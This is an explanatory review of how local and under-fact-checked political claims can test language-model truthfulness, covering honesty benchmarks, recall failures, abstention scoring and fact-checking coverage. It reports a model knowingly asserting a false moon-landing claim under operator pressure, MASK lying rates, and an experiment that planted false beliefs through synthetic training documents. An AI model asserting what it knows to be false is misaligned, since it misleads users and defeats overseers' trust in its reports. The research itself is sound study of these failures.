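# Local, regional and non-English political claims as tests of language-model truthfulness

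## What does a low-rebuttal test measure?

A language model is a program that writes text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Developers train a model on an enormous body of writing, its training data, and the model retains some of that writing in its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Many people now ask these systems whether a political claim is true. Researchers measure the quality of the answers mostly by collecting claims with known verdicts and counting how often a model's answer matches the verdict.

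That count means more for some claims than for others. One false claim is that Barack Obama was born in Kenya. Another, invented for illustration, is that Councillor Hale cast the deciding vote to close the public library in the town of Tarnbridge in March 2024. Suppose that Hale had left the council in November 2023, and that the local paper reported both the departure and the vote, but nobody wrote an article rebutting the claim.

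A model that answers "false" to the Obama claim may only be repeating a verdict that newspapers, encyclopedias and fact-checkers have published many times since 2008, often in almost the words of the question. A rebuttal here means any published text that says a particular claim is false, usually with an explanation. The most formal kind is a fact-check, an article in which a journalist or specialist organisation examines one claim, gives a verdict and lays out the evidence. With enough rebuttals in its training data, a model can link the claim to the verdict without weighing any evidence about where Obama was born. The Hale claim has too few rebuttals for that, so a model has to work out "false" from the dates of the departure and the vote, or else reply that it cannot tell. A right answer about Obama is therefore weaker evidence of a model's truthfulness than a right answer about Hale.

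The Hale story is a low-rebuttal claim, meaning that somebody could check it but the training data probably contains few or no rebuttals of it. Many such claims come from local politics, smaller countries' elections and politics in languages with little published text, because fact-checkers cover so few of the claims made there. Low-rebuttal claims are useful for testing truth-tracking, which means using related facts and the reliability of sources to judge whether a claim is true, and not only recalling a verdict. The test is imperfect because a model can also guess, and "false" is a good guess for anything that sounds like a rumour. *Scaling Truth* (Qazi, Khan and colleagues, 2025) gathered 137,393 fact-checked claims with a clear verdict, of which 125,215 were false.

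The "probably" in that definition is needed because outsiders can rarely inspect training data. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 lists public web text, public and private datasets, and text generated by other models. The company's web crawler skips pages that require a password or sign-in, so the training data would not include a local paper behind a subscriber login unless its text came from another source. The same document gives June 2026 as the training cutoff, the date after which the training data holds little or nothing. A model cannot have learned a rebuttal published after its cutoff, so Qazi and colleagues tested later claims separately. But if a claim is about an event after the cutoff, the model also lacks the facts needed to judge it. A new rumour about an old event is more informative, because the training data can include the facts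 but not the rebuttal.

### Accuracy and honesty

If a model answers that Hale did cast the vote, the answer is inaccurate. It is dishonest only if it also contradicts what the model itself holds to be true. *HACK* (2025), a paper on kinds of model error, credits a version of this distinction to a 2021 paper by Owain Evans and colleagues. The best-known attempt to measure accuracy and honesty separately is *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025; MASK stands for Model Alignment between Statements and Knowledge).

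Each of the benchmark's 1,500 examples starts from a proposition with a known answer, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. The researchers first put the question neutrally, three times over, and for yes-or-no propositions they add two related questions. If the replies agree, they record the shared answer as the model's belief, B. "Belief" here is a behavioural term for a stable answer in the absence of pressure, and it does not settle whether a model believes things as people do. Next comes a prompt that gives the model a reason to assert something false, for instance a request for a press statement on behalf of someone whom the truth would embarrass. A second language model reads the reply and extracts the position it takes, the statement S. With T for the truth, the definitions are short:

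- The model is accurate when B = T.
- The model lies when S ≠ B and the setting is one in which a reader is supposed to accept S as true.

A model can therefore be honest but wrong, if it consistently answers that Hale cast the vote and writes the same in a campaign leaflet. If it answers the neutral question correctly but still blames Hale in the leaflet, it is being dishonest.

Ren and colleagues found that, across 27 models, the computing power spent on training had a rank correlation of 0.87 with accuracy and −0.60 with honesty, so a rising accuracy score is no evidence of rising honesty. Among the ten prominent models for which they list lying rates, the rates ranged from 26.6% of examples for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for Grok 2. The models they tested date from early 2025 or before. *Replicating the MASK benchmark on the latest frontier models*, a preview of an independent project,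 reports that accuracy still rises with computing power among seven newer models. Most of the seven fit the earlier pattern on honesty, but two are far more honest than it predicts.

A case from September 2026 shows dishonesty that ignorance doesn't explain. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 scored lower on MASK than the company's other models since Claude Mythos Preview. When a system prompt (an operator's standing instructions to a model) pushed it to do so, the model wrote that the moon landing was faked. Its written reasoning identified the claim as false and judged the request "low-harm". The moon-landing hoax has been rebutted for decades, and evidently a model can have those rebuttals available and still assert the falsehood.

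If a model's neutral answers vary, *MASK* records "no belief" and counts the example as not a lie. According to Scale Labs' *MASK* leaderboard page, this raises the honesty scores of models whose beliefs are unclear, and evasive or belief-free responses make up roughly 25–35% of the total. Some of the benchmark's claims are obscure. For example, a sample record in the UK AI Security Institute's documentation for *MASK* asks whether a named man submitted fraudulent absentee-ballot requests. A model that knows nothing about that case cannot lie about it by *MASK*'s definition, so a high honesty score on low-rebuttal claims could come from ignorance.

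### Why a model might get the Hale claim wrong

One explanation is **missing knowledge**. The model lacks the facts, perhaps because its training data contained nothing about Tarnbridge's council. It should then abstain by giving no definite verdict, for example by saying "I cannot verify this." Models often guess instead. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-V3, when asked for a date and told to answer only if it knew, gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. Such false confidence might loosely be called dishonest, but it is not a lie under MASK's definition, because the model had no belief for the answer to contradict.

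It is harder than it looks to establish that a fact is missing. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To see whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the original passage up to the point where the fact appears and checked whether it could supply the rest. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95–98% of the facts. Asked ordinary questions, without the chance to reason first, they failed on about a quarter to a third. Obscurity hurt retrieval much more than storage:

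| Gemini 3 Pro | Most-visited fifth of pages | Least-visited fifth of pages |
|---|---|---|
| Facts stored | 99.5% | 94.5% |
| Stored facts recalled without reasoning | 84.6% | 63.3% |

When reasoning models worked through the question first, they recovered 40–65% of the stored facts they had otherwise missed. A model that cannot retrieve a fact should still abstain, whether or not the fact is stored, but more reasoning can sometimes recover a stored fact, though it can hardly ever supply a missing one. Calderon and colleagues tested facts from Wikipedia and caution that their results may not carry over to other sources. Wikipedia is a favorable case, because even a little-visited page is better documented than most council meetings.

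The error may instead be an **inference failure**, in which the model has the relevant facts but does not draw the conclusion. For example, it may answer that Hale left the council in November 2023 and that the council voted in March 2024, but still answer "yes" when asked whether Hale cast the deciding vote. A good model would combine the two dates, answer "no" and explain that Hale had left before the vote.

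Models often fail to combine facts they know when they have to answer without reasoning first. In *ImplicitHop*, Detkov, Karish and colleagues (2026) built questions that chain together facts from the database Wikidata, such as the birth year of the director of *Jaws*. They switched reasoning off and kept only chains in which the model could answer every link correctly. DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron models combined two remembered facts correctly 37–64% of the time, and four or more at most 12% of the time. When the prompt supplied the two facts, every model succeeded every time. One explanation from earlier research, reviewed in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026), is that a model often retrieves the linking fact correctly but its later layers fail to use it. *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?* (2026) also found the problem in multilingual tests, with failure rates of up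 to 18% on combined questions whose two parts the model had answered correctly.

These figures probably overstate the difficulty for a model that reasons before it answers. They also come from questions that ask for a name or a year, and checking a claim that already contains Hale's name may be easier than producing the name. An inference failure is not dishonesty, because the model never reached the conclusion that its answer contradicts.

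The remaining possibility is an **expression failure**, in which the model's internal state separates true from false but its answer does not reflect this. Researchers look for this with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing a text) to see what information they carry. They commonly grade a probe by its AUROC, the chance that it scores a randomly chosen true claim above a randomly chosen false one; 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect.

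In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) used a probe of this sort on three small open models, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B. They sampled 1,000 answers to each of about 1,700 questions and measured how often each scoring method ranked a correct answer above an incorrect one, which is closely related to AUROC. The probe beat every method based on the models' output probabilities, by a relative average of 40%, though the gap was 57% for Gemma and only 14% for Llama. For 9% of questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced that answer in 1,000 tries.

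That result is not evidence of lying. A model that cannot produce a name it knows is different from Mythos 5.1, which wrote in its reasoning that a claim was false and then asserted it. The term "expression failure" covers both cases. Of the three explanations, only expression failure bears on whether a model asserts what it believes is false, because in the other two the model has no contrary belief to suppress. The remedy is for the model's answer to match its internal judgment, regardless of who is asking or what they want to hear.

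All three can produce the same wrong sentence about Hale. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) propose a simple test to tell some of the cases apart, which is to rephrase the question about ten times without adding hints. If the model answers any version correctly, the knowledge was accessible; if it answers none correctly, the knowledge is probably absent or inaccessible. The method suits questions with many possible answers but doesn't work for true-or-false claims, because a model guessing at random will be right at least once in ten tries 99.9% of the time.

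### Scoring answers and abstentions

If abstention is sometimes the right response, a score has to treat it differently from an error. Ordinary accuracy treats them the same. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) criticises the usual practice for giving a confident mistake the same mark as a suitably hedged one. Qazi and colleagues use three measures instead of ordinary accuracy. Let C be the number of correct verdicts, W the number of wrong verdicts and A the number of abstentions.

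- Selective accuracy = C / (C + W), the share of definite verdicts that are correct.
- Certainty rate = (C + W) / (C + W + A), the share of all claims that get a definite verdict.
- Abstention-friendly accuracy = (C + A) / (C + W + A), the share of all claims on which the model avoids a wrong verdict.

Their rule for a definite verdict is strict. A reply with "probably", "possibly" or "partly" in it counts as an abstention.

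Suppose two models each judge 100 claims about town councils.

| | Bold model | Cautious model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct / wrong / abstained | 60 / 30 / 10 | 36 / 4 / 60 |
| Ordinary accuracy | 60% | 36% |
| Selective accuracy | 67% | 90% |
| Certainty rate | 90% | 40% |
| Abstention-friendly accuracy | 70% | 96% |

Ordinary accuracy favours the bold model, even though that model gives 30 wrong verdicts and the cautious one gives 4. Abstention-friendly accuracy has the opposite weakness, because a model that always abstains scores 100%. Subtracting wrong answers from correct ones, with abstentions counted as zero, puts the two models almost level, at 30 for the bold one and 32 for the cautious one. Anthropic reports a net score of this kind on a general-knowledge test, where Mythos 5.1 scored about the same as its predecessor, Mythos 5, while giving more right answers and more wrong ones.

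The invented pair is close to real behaviour. On 5,000 claims in 47 languages, Qazi and colleagues found that Llama-2-7B gave definite verdicts on up to 88% of claims, with a selective accuracy of around 60%. GPT-4o reached 89% selective accuracy, but its rates of definite verdicts fell below 40%. Both models are old now, but they are still difficult to compare, because selective accuracy counts only the claims on which a model gives a verdict, and for a cautious model those may be the easy ones. The researchers also compared models only on claims that every model had given a verdict on, and the smaller models were still more confident and less accurate.

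## Which political claims go unrebutted, and why might that matter to a model?

The Hale story is invented, but real councillors are in much the same position. Stencel, Ryan and colleagues reviewed fact-checking during the 2022 US midterm elections in *Vast gaps in fact-checking across the U.S. allow politicians to elude scrutiny* (2023), a report for the Duke Reporters' Lab, which tracks fact-checkers. They found 50 local fact-checking projects in 25 states and the District of Columbia. In the other 25 states, no local or statewide outlet consistently checked political statements. In Ohio, one of those states, two candidates in the 13th congressional district accused each other of lying, and voters had no local outlet to check who was right.

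Between 1 January 2022 and election day, the 50 projects published 976 fact-checks covering more than 1,300 claims. Few of those claims came from the lower levels of politics:

| Office | Holders | Holders with a claim checked | Claims checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governor | 50 | 19 (38%) | 130 |
| US senator | 100 | 16 (16%) | 61 |
| US representative | 435 | 33 (8%) | 96 |
| State legislator | 7,386 | 47 (0.6%) | 77 |
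| Mayor of a city of 30,000 or more | over 1,400 | 7 (0.5%) | 11 |

By comparison, national fact-checkers checked President Joe Biden's claims more than 100 times. The table does not list town councillors, and a place like Tarnbridge would probably be too small for its mayor to be included.

These figures count politicians rather than false statements. Many state legislators probably said nothing in 2022 that a fact-checker would have wanted to examine, so the 0.6% doesn't mean that 99.4% of false statements went unanswered. National organisations such as PolitiFact also cover some state races, and an opponent's press release or a letter to the local paper can serve as a rebuttal. But press releases and letters seem unlikely to make up a difference this large.

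Worldwide, the Lab's *2026 census* (Ryan, 2026) counted 437 active fact-checking projects on 1 June 2026, in 116 countries and 70 languages. The United States has about 60 of them and India about two dozen, while the other 114 countries average three each. Dozens of countries and the great majority of the world's languages have none. The projects are often small, too. The International Fact-Checking Network's *State of the Fact-Checkers Report 2025* (2026), a survey of 141 organisations, found that 35.5% had five or fewer full-time employees.

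In January 2025 Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, announced that it would end its US programme of paying outside fact-checkers. The supply of fact-checking has shrunk modestly since then. The Lab's count fell from a peak of 464 projects in 2024 to 441 at the end of 2025. Ten projects opened during 2025 and more than 30 stopped. The US total fell from 65 to 61. In mid-2025, *2025 census* (Ryan, 2025) put the volume of fact-check articles about 6% below the 2024 level. That estimate relies on a tagging system called ClaimReview, which most American local projects did not use in 2022, so it is a poor guide to local coverage.

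Meta formally ended its fact-checking programme only in the United States, but Africa, Asia, Europe and South America each lost a handful of fact-checking projects in 2025 too, so Meta's decision only partly explains the losses. The International Fact-Checking Network also points to the closure of USAID, the American foreign-aid agency, which had funded media in many poorer countries. Among the organisations the network surveyed, the average share of revenue that came from Meta fell from 45.5% to 34.3% in a year, and 38.3% of the organisations cut staff. The proportion covering elections and political claims fell from 95.6% to 87.6%.

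AI developers can reach most of what fact-checkers publish. Of the surveyed organisations, 96.4% have no paywall on their fact-checks. Only 14.6% block AI crawlers, the programs that collect web text for developers, while 62.8% do not and the rest were unsure. So rebuttals are scarce mostly because nobody writes them. The recent cuts should matter most for claims about politics since 2025, because most older fact-checks stay online and can be used to train the next model.

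### What a model could learn from a rebuttal

Suppose the county newspaper had published a fact-check of the Hale story. The headline calls the story false, the text gives the dates of Hale's departure and the library vote, and the last paragraph traces the story to a Facebook page that had earlier invented a parking charge. Each time this article appears in training, the model's weights shift to make the text slightly more probable. With enough repetition, the model could learn several different things from it.

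The simplest thing for the model to learn is the verdict, which it can then repeat, as it might for the Obama claim. Learning the verdict doesn't help it judge any other claim about Hale.

The article also contains facts that contradict the claim. A model that had learned the dates of the departure and the vote could reject both the library story and a new story in which Hale voted for a tax rise in February 2024. To do so, it would have to retrieve the dates and combine them, and models in Detkov and colleagues' experiments often failed at that when they answered without reasoning first. A model could learn the dates without any rebuttal, because ordinary reports of the departure and the vote also contain them.

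Finally, the model might learn that the Facebook page is unreliable and give less weight to its later posts, including claims about other people. It would need more than one article to learn this, because the page's name would have to appear alongside enough false statements to form a pattern.

Without the fact-check, only the first of these is certain to be missing. The model may still have learned the dates from the local paper, and it may have some evidence that the page is unreliable if others have exposed false claims on it. But a town that no fact-checker covers probably gets little reporting of any kind, so the facts tend to be missing along with the rebuttal.

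### How recall depends on repetition

The evidence on how much repetition a model needs to learn something comes from ordinary facts, so it applies to verdicts on political claims only by analogy. For *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022), Kandpal, Deng and colleagues searched the training data of open models for documents that mention both the subject of a quiz question and its answer, such as Dante and Florence. BLOOM-176B, a large open model of the time, correctly answered about 25% of questions with around ten such documents and more than 55% of those with around 10,000.

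Whether the two names appeared together mattered. Among questions where fewer than five documents mentioned both, the number of documents mentioning only one no longer correlated with accuracy. If verdicts behave like facts, a hundred articles about Hale and another hundred about the library would do little to help a model recall who cast the vote, unless some of them mentioned both.

Kandpal and colleagues checked in two ways whether rare facts are simply harder questions. Human annotators who could read the relevant text did best on the rarest questions, which is the reverse of the models' pattern. The researchers also retrained a model of 4.8 billion parameters (individual weights) after deleting the relevant documents for a sample of questions. Accuracy dropped significantly on questions that had originally had many documents, which suggests that those documents had caused the higher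 accuracy. The document counts are rough, though, because only a third of the 300 matched documents the researchers sampled and read contained enough information to answer the question.

*When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022) measured how well known a subject is by its monthly Wikipedia page views. On the 4,000 least popular of its 14,000 questions, a GPT-Neo model with 6 billion parameters scored 15%, one with 20 billion scored 16%, and OpenAI's much larger GPT-3 scored 19%. The paper concluded that models of any practical size would cover little obscure knowledge. Later tests by Calderon and colleagues contradict this as a forecast about storage. The best models had stored nearly all the obscure facts and had more trouble retrieving them.

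Models may have less trouble retrieving what they know when judging a claim than when answering an open question. Calderon and colleagues asked models about each fact in both directions, for example where Oasis played their first gig and which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. Models did worse when the question reversed the order of the original text, but when given a list of options, they picked the right answer about equally well in both directions. Judging a claim is more like choosing from a list than producing a name, so a model may recognise that a claim is wrong even when it could not have supplied the right answer.

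When a model fails to recall a fact, its wrong answer often follows a pattern. In *Popular but Wrong*, Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025) asked six models, none newer than Alibaba's Qwen2.5 series, to name the directors of films, the performers of songs and the birthplaces of basketball players. How often the subject and the answer appeared together on Wikipedia predicted accuracy better than how well known either one was.

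About 40–70% of the wrong answers from GPT-3.5, the version of ChatGPT tested, were better known than the right answer, depending on the topic. About 20–40% appeared together with the subject of the question more often than the right answer did. The tendency to give famous answers was clear for basketball, where the median wrong city had links from 186 Wikipedia language editions, compared with 75 for the median right city. It was absent for films, where the typical wrong director had links from 5 editions and the typical right one from 21. For films and songs, the models were more confident in a wrong answer when it was closely associated with the subject.

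Political rumours tend to link names that are already connected. Hale did sit on the council and the council did vote on the library, so many articles probably mention both Hale and the library. A model that relies on association would rate the false claim as likely, perhaps with some confidence.

### When people repeat a falsehood

Repetition strengthens a model's recall of false statements as well as true ones. *TruthfulQA* (2021), a benchmark of 817 questions, measures what it calls imitative falsehoods, which are false answers that a model gives because people often write them. A model that imitates human writing better may also reproduce common misconceptions more closely, so the paper judged that making models larger was unlikely to solve the problem on its own. It found the large models of 2021 much less truthful than people. It also warns that a good score does not imply truthfulness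 in a specialised domain, and local politics is highly specialised.

The benchmark's questions concern well-known misconceptions, but the idea behind it can be extended to obscure claims with a rough calculation. Suppose a model only imitates, that *s* documents in its training data support a claim and that *r* rebut it. The chance that it calls the claim true is then

*s* / (*s* + *r*).

If a model's chance of repeating a claim equalled the share of documents supporting it, 1,000 supporting documents and 9,000 rebuttals would give a 10% chance. Two supporting documents and no rebuttals would give 100%, but one rebuttal would lower that to 67% and three would lower it to 40%. Real models do not count documents this way. With so few documents, a model's answer probably depends more on how plausible the story sounds, how the user words the question and how strongly later training has discouraged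 it from repeating rumours. The same model could therefore be right about one councillor and wrong about another for reasons that have little to do with the evidence.

Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested whether training favours truth when the data contains truth and error in equal amounts. Krestnikov trained small models from scratch on mathematics problems, giving each problem one correct and one incorrect solution. The measure was the correct solution's share of the probability that a model assigned to all the solutions in question:

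share = P(correct) / [P(correct) + sum of P(each possible false solution)].

A model that only imitated would score 50%. When the errors were random, the model with 86 million parameters preferred the correct solution 59.0% of the time, a modest preference for the truth. When all the errors followed a single false rule, the share was 48.8%, and most of the shortfall from 50% came from differences in length between the solutions. The model then had no preference for the truth, and models favored whichever rule was more common. When 60% of the solutions followed the false rule, the models preferred the false solution in 72% of pairs; at 80%, they preferred it in 90%.

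Krestnikov also rewrote Wikipedia paragraphs so that, for instance, every "France" became "Japan", and the models again failed to favour the true version. The one exception was a false rule that corrupted only the first multiplication in a problem. There the models favoured the correct solution, with a share of 55.6%, and Krestnikov cannot fully explain why.

A rumour that always circulates in the same form is more like the single false rule than like random error. Ten incompatible versions of the Hale story might give a model a clue that something is wrong with it, but ten copies of one post would not. However, the largest models in these experiments had about 3 billion parameters, and Krestnikov makes no claims about commercial systems. Those systems are also trained further on how to answer questions, which may teach a caution that imitation alone does not.

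### Training on corrections and warning labels

Other researchers have trained models on false claims with a warning or correction attached. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, instead presented the claims as fact. For each of 24 false claims, they generated 40,000 documents in the form of news articles, textbooks and academic papers, then trained Llama 3.3 70B on these and the same number of ordinary web pages. One claim was that Kansas's 2022 abortion amendment had passed by 52% to 48%, when voters had rejected it. The model usually came to treat such claims as true and defended them when another model argued against them.

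The researchers then put a notice at the top of every document saying that it was synthetic and intended to make language models believe something false. A longer version also identified the false parts. The notices weakened the model's belief only in egregious claims, such as that gravity follows an inverse cube law. They had little or no effect on more plausible claims, even though the model readily identified the documents as false when asked directly. Training the model on conversations in which it was instructed to pretend that the false facts were true did prevent it from believing them.

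This is discouraging for local politics, where false claims are usually plausible. Hale, for example, could easily have cast that vote. But the labeled documents were quite different from fact-checks. After the warning, each went on for hundreds of words as though the claim were true, whereas a fact-check consists mostly of evidence against the claim. The experiment comes close to testing a verdict without the contradicting facts, and it suggests that such a verdict has little effect when the model has no other reason to doubt the claim.

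Belief typically appeared after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, and less plausible claims needed more. Few local rumours, such as a story about a town council, will ever appear in that many documents. A handful of posts might not create a belief that a rebuttal would need to correct, though someone could deliberately plant many more.

The evidence on unreliable sources is mixed. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on statements that each carried one of two random strings as a source tag. In the first stage, statements with one tag agreed with the rest of the data and statements with the other contradicted it. In the second stage, the model was trained on new statements, with only the tag to show whether they were reliable. It absorbed more of those with the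 reliable tag. The difference was small but grew with model size and with how consistently the tag had predicted the truth. However, in a test that asked directly for the name behind an alias, the model did better with statements carrying a tag it had never seen before than with those carrying the reliable one.

Slocum and colleagues looked for a similar effect by rewriting their documents to make the people and institutions in them seem more or less credible, but this barely changed what the model believed. The two findings are compatible if a model learns to distrust a source only from a long and consistent record. Krasheninnikov and colleagues' first stage provided such a record, with about 1,000 statements for each tag. A national hoax site that fact-checkers have followed for years may have a comparable record, but the Facebook page behind the Hale story would not.

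Rebuttals of other claims might still help. Raza, Qureshi and colleagues (2025), in *Just as Humans Need Vaccines, So Do Models*, argue that false claims share habits of language, such as vague appeals to "some experts", and that a model can learn to recognise them. They trained four small open models on 1,611 false claims about politics, health and science, each paired with a fact-checker's correction. These made up 5% of the training examples, and the rest were truthful questions and answers. On 200 false claims that the models had not seen in this training, the average rejection rate rose from 45.8% to 76.0%. For Mistral-7B, the researchers also varied the proportion of corrections:

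| Corrections in the training mix | False claims rejected |
|---|---|
| None | 47.5% |
| 2% | 64.5% |
| 5% | 79.0% |
| 10% | 83.5% |
| 20% | 85.0% |

Most of the gain came from the first few per cent. The gain carried over only partly between subjects. After training on health claims alone, a model rejected 84.2% of new health claims but 61.8% of political ones.

Every claim in the rejection test was false, so a model that had merely learned to reject more claims of every kind would have improved just as much. General knowledge scores barely moved at the 5% dose, so the training did no broad damage, but that does not show how the models would treat a true claim that sounds like a rumour. Raza and colleagues list excessive refusal as an open question. The models date from 2023 and 2024, and all have 8 billion parameters or fewer.

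None of these experiments varies the number of rebuttals of a single political claim while holding the number of supporting documents fixed. The text for such a study would be cheap to generate, since Slocum and colleagues paid about $80 for each set of 40,000 documents. Researchers could train copies of one model on the same false articles about an invented councillor, then add zero, one, ten or a hundred fact-checks. Other copies would get the same dates as in the fact-checks, but in ordinary news reports that don't mention the rumour. If the news reports worked as well as the fact-checks, the main problem for places like Tarnbridge would be the loss of local reporting, and the lack of fact-checkers would matter much less.

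## Do models judge claims about local affairs less accurately?

Nobody seems to have run that experiment, but several teams have tested models on local affairs, and most of the scores are low. How low they are depends on whether abstentions count as failures. *Fact-checking AI-generated news reports* (Yao, Sun and Xue, 2025) reports the widest gap between local and national claims. GPT-4o failed on 38.9% of claims from national news stories and 79.6% of claims from local ones. But most of the failures were abstentions, and for some of the local claims, abstaining was correct.

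### Claims from invented news stories

Yao and colleagues had GPT-4o and GLM-4, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, write 92 news stories that each contained something false. Some stories described impossible events, such as a return to basketball by Kobe Bryant, who died in 2020. Others had one wrong detail, such as the date of a real tennis final. The researchers extracted 1,337 checkable claims by hand, rewrote each so it made sense on its own, and searched the web to check whether it was true. Both models then judged the claims from memory, with a prompt that gave the date as 1 August 2024.

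A reply counted as an error if it gave the wrong verdict, gave the right verdict for a wrong reason, or gave no verdict. By that standard, both models did much worse on local stories, whichever model had written them:

| Judge and author of the stories | Errors on national claims | Errors on local claims |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o judging GPT-4o | 38.9% of 496 | 79.6% of 201 |
| GLM-4 judging GPT-4o | 50.8% of 496 | 86.1% of 201 |
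| GPT-4o judging GLM-4 | 31.0% of 462 | 74.7% of 178 |
| GLM-4 judging GLM-4 | 42.0% of 462 | 73.6% of 178 |

When GPT-4o judged its own stories, 315 of its 353 errors were abstentions, 33 were wrong verdicts, and 5 were right verdicts with bad reasons. Since only 38 errors were not abstentions, at least 122 of the 160 errors on local claims were abstentions.

One of the local claims was that Watertown, Massachusetts, would host a free rave at Arsenal Park on 15 July 2024. A model had invented the rave, so the training data could hardly contain a report or a denial of it. When asked about the expected crowd, one model said it could not provide information about future events and suggested checking local listings. This sensible answer counted as an error. The only evidence against the rave is that nobody announced it. The Hale story would be a fairer test of judgment, because a well-informed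 model could refute it from two dates.

Measures that treat abstentions separately lead to a different conclusion. Across all 697 claims from its own stories, GPT-4o gave a verdict on 55% (its certainty rate), and 91% of those verdicts were correct (its selective accuracy). Yao and colleagues do not divide the 33 wrong verdicts between local and national claims. Selective accuracy on local claims could therefore be anywhere from about 55%, if all the wrong verdicts concerned local claims, to 100%, if none did. On national claims it was at least 90%. GPT-4o clearly gave fewer verdicts on local claims, but those verdicts may or may not have been less accurate.

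The comparison also mixes locality with fame. The national stories feature Olympic ceremonies, basketball stars and Grand Slam finals, and a model can reject many false claims about these from well-known facts. Few of the example claims that Yao and colleagues print are political. Local stories about famous politicians, or national stories about obscure agencies, would help to separate the effect of locality from that of fame.

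The researchers suggest that lasting facts, such as a tennis player's nationality, are easier to judge than events, which might explain part of the gap if local stories contained more events. It would be unwise to rely on this explanation, because the difference between lasting facts and events depends heavily on the settings. With randomness switched off, as in the table above, GPT-4o abstained on 47% of the lasting facts and 45% of the events from its own stories. A difference appeared only when the researchers turned randomness up and took a majority of five answers, which changed the rates to 16% and 55%.

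### True claims, false claims and the effect of search

GPT-4o did much better on true claims than on false ones. Without search, it accepted 87% of the true claims in its own stories but rejected only 38% of the false ones. Again, most of the difference came from abstentions, since it accepted only 5.5% of the false claims.

Entire stories were easier to judge. GPT-4o rejected 36 of its own 47 stories and abstained on two, perhaps because one recognisable falsehood is enough to reject a story. Every story contained a falsehood, though, so a model that rejected all of them indiscriminately would also have scored well.

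Yao and colleagues then entered each claim from GPT-4o's stories into Google and gave GPT-4o up to five results. Abstentions fell from 45% of claims to 16%, and wrong verdicts rose from 4.7% to 13%. The effect was very different for true and false claims:

| GPT-4o's reply | True claims, no search | True claims, search | False claims, no search | False claims, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct verdict | 87% | 67% | 38% | 70% |
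| Correct verdict, wrong reason | 0% | 0.6% | 0.9% | 1.9% |
| Wrong verdict | 2.4% | 15% | 5.5% | 13% |
| No verdict | 11% | 18% | 56% | 16% |

Search made GPT-4o much more likely to call claims false. Its "false" verdicts rose from 210 to 405, while its "true" verdicts rose only from 172 to 180. The "true" verdicts also became less reliable, as 83% were right without search and only 62% with it.

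Overall, search still raised the net score (correct minus wrong verdicts) from 316 to 401. But 532 of the 697 claims were false, so a program that called everything false would have been right 76% of the time, compared with 71% for GPT-4o with search. A test with equal numbers of true and false claims would better show whether search helped the model tell them apart or mainly made it call more claims false.

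Google returned no results for 114 of the claims. GPT-4o still gave a verdict on 74 of them, and 64 of those verdicts were right. Yao and colleagues suspect that the prompt, which introduced "related search snippets" and then supplied none, encouraged the model to guess "false". A lack of search results is reasonable evidence that a claim about the Olympics is false, because a real event would have left some trace online, but it is much weaker evidence for a claim about a town council, whose real decisions may leave almost none.

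One of these cases did involve local government. The claim attributed a statement about a university's building project to Watertown's town manager. With no search results, GPT-4o labeled the claim false and, without evidence, attributed the statement to the town council president instead. A reply like that could start a new false claim about a real official.

Yao and colleagues traced 55 of the 92 wrong verdicts reached with search to irrelevant search results, 10 to missing results and 27 to faulty reasoning. They do not report outcomes with search separately for local stories, so the improvement may have come mostly from national claims, where there was more to find.

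### Tests of local knowledge

Other studies ask models for local facts instead of asking them to judge false claims. The largest, *LOCALBENCH* (Gao, Xu and Thebault-Spieker, 2026), has 14,782 questions about 526 US counties. Of the questions, 6,120 came from census and other official data, 4,662 from local news articles of 2020 and 2021, and 4,000 from local Reddit forums between January 2024 and March 2025. The instructions for writing the questions give "Which consulting firm was hired in June 2025 to evaluate Athens' zoning?" as a good example.

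The researchers tested 11 models, two of them both with and without web search, which makes 13 set-ups. Another model graded the non-numerical answers and agreed with human graders in 96% of 200 sampled cases. A numerical answer had to be within 2% of the true figure. These were the results for the main commercial models:

| Model | Non-numerical answers correct | Numerical answers correct |
|---|---|---|
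| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 56.8% | 12.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.5% | 12.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 47.0% | 6.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 43.7% | 8.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 43.2% | 7.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 39.7% | 7.1% |
| GPT-4.1 with search | 35.6% | 15.5% |
| GPT-4o | 32.8% | 6.2% |

The paper's summary states that search improved Gemini's accuracy by 13.6% and reduced that of GPT models by 11.4%, but both figures are percentage points. The GPT figure is GPT-4.1's drop from 47.0% to 35.6%, a relative loss of about a quarter. The Gemini figure appears to compare two different models, because 13.6 points is the gap between Gemini 2.5 Pro with search and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash without it. Search raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's own score by 4.3 points.

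GPT-4.1 also answered fewer questions when it had search, but that does not explain the fall. It answered 92.9% of the non-numerical questions and got about 38% of those right, still well below 47%. Gao and colleagues suggest that the model handled conflicting or low-quality search results badly. On numerical questions, search more than doubled its score, from 6.2% to 15.5%, perhaps because official statistics are easier to look up than decisions reported in county newspapers.

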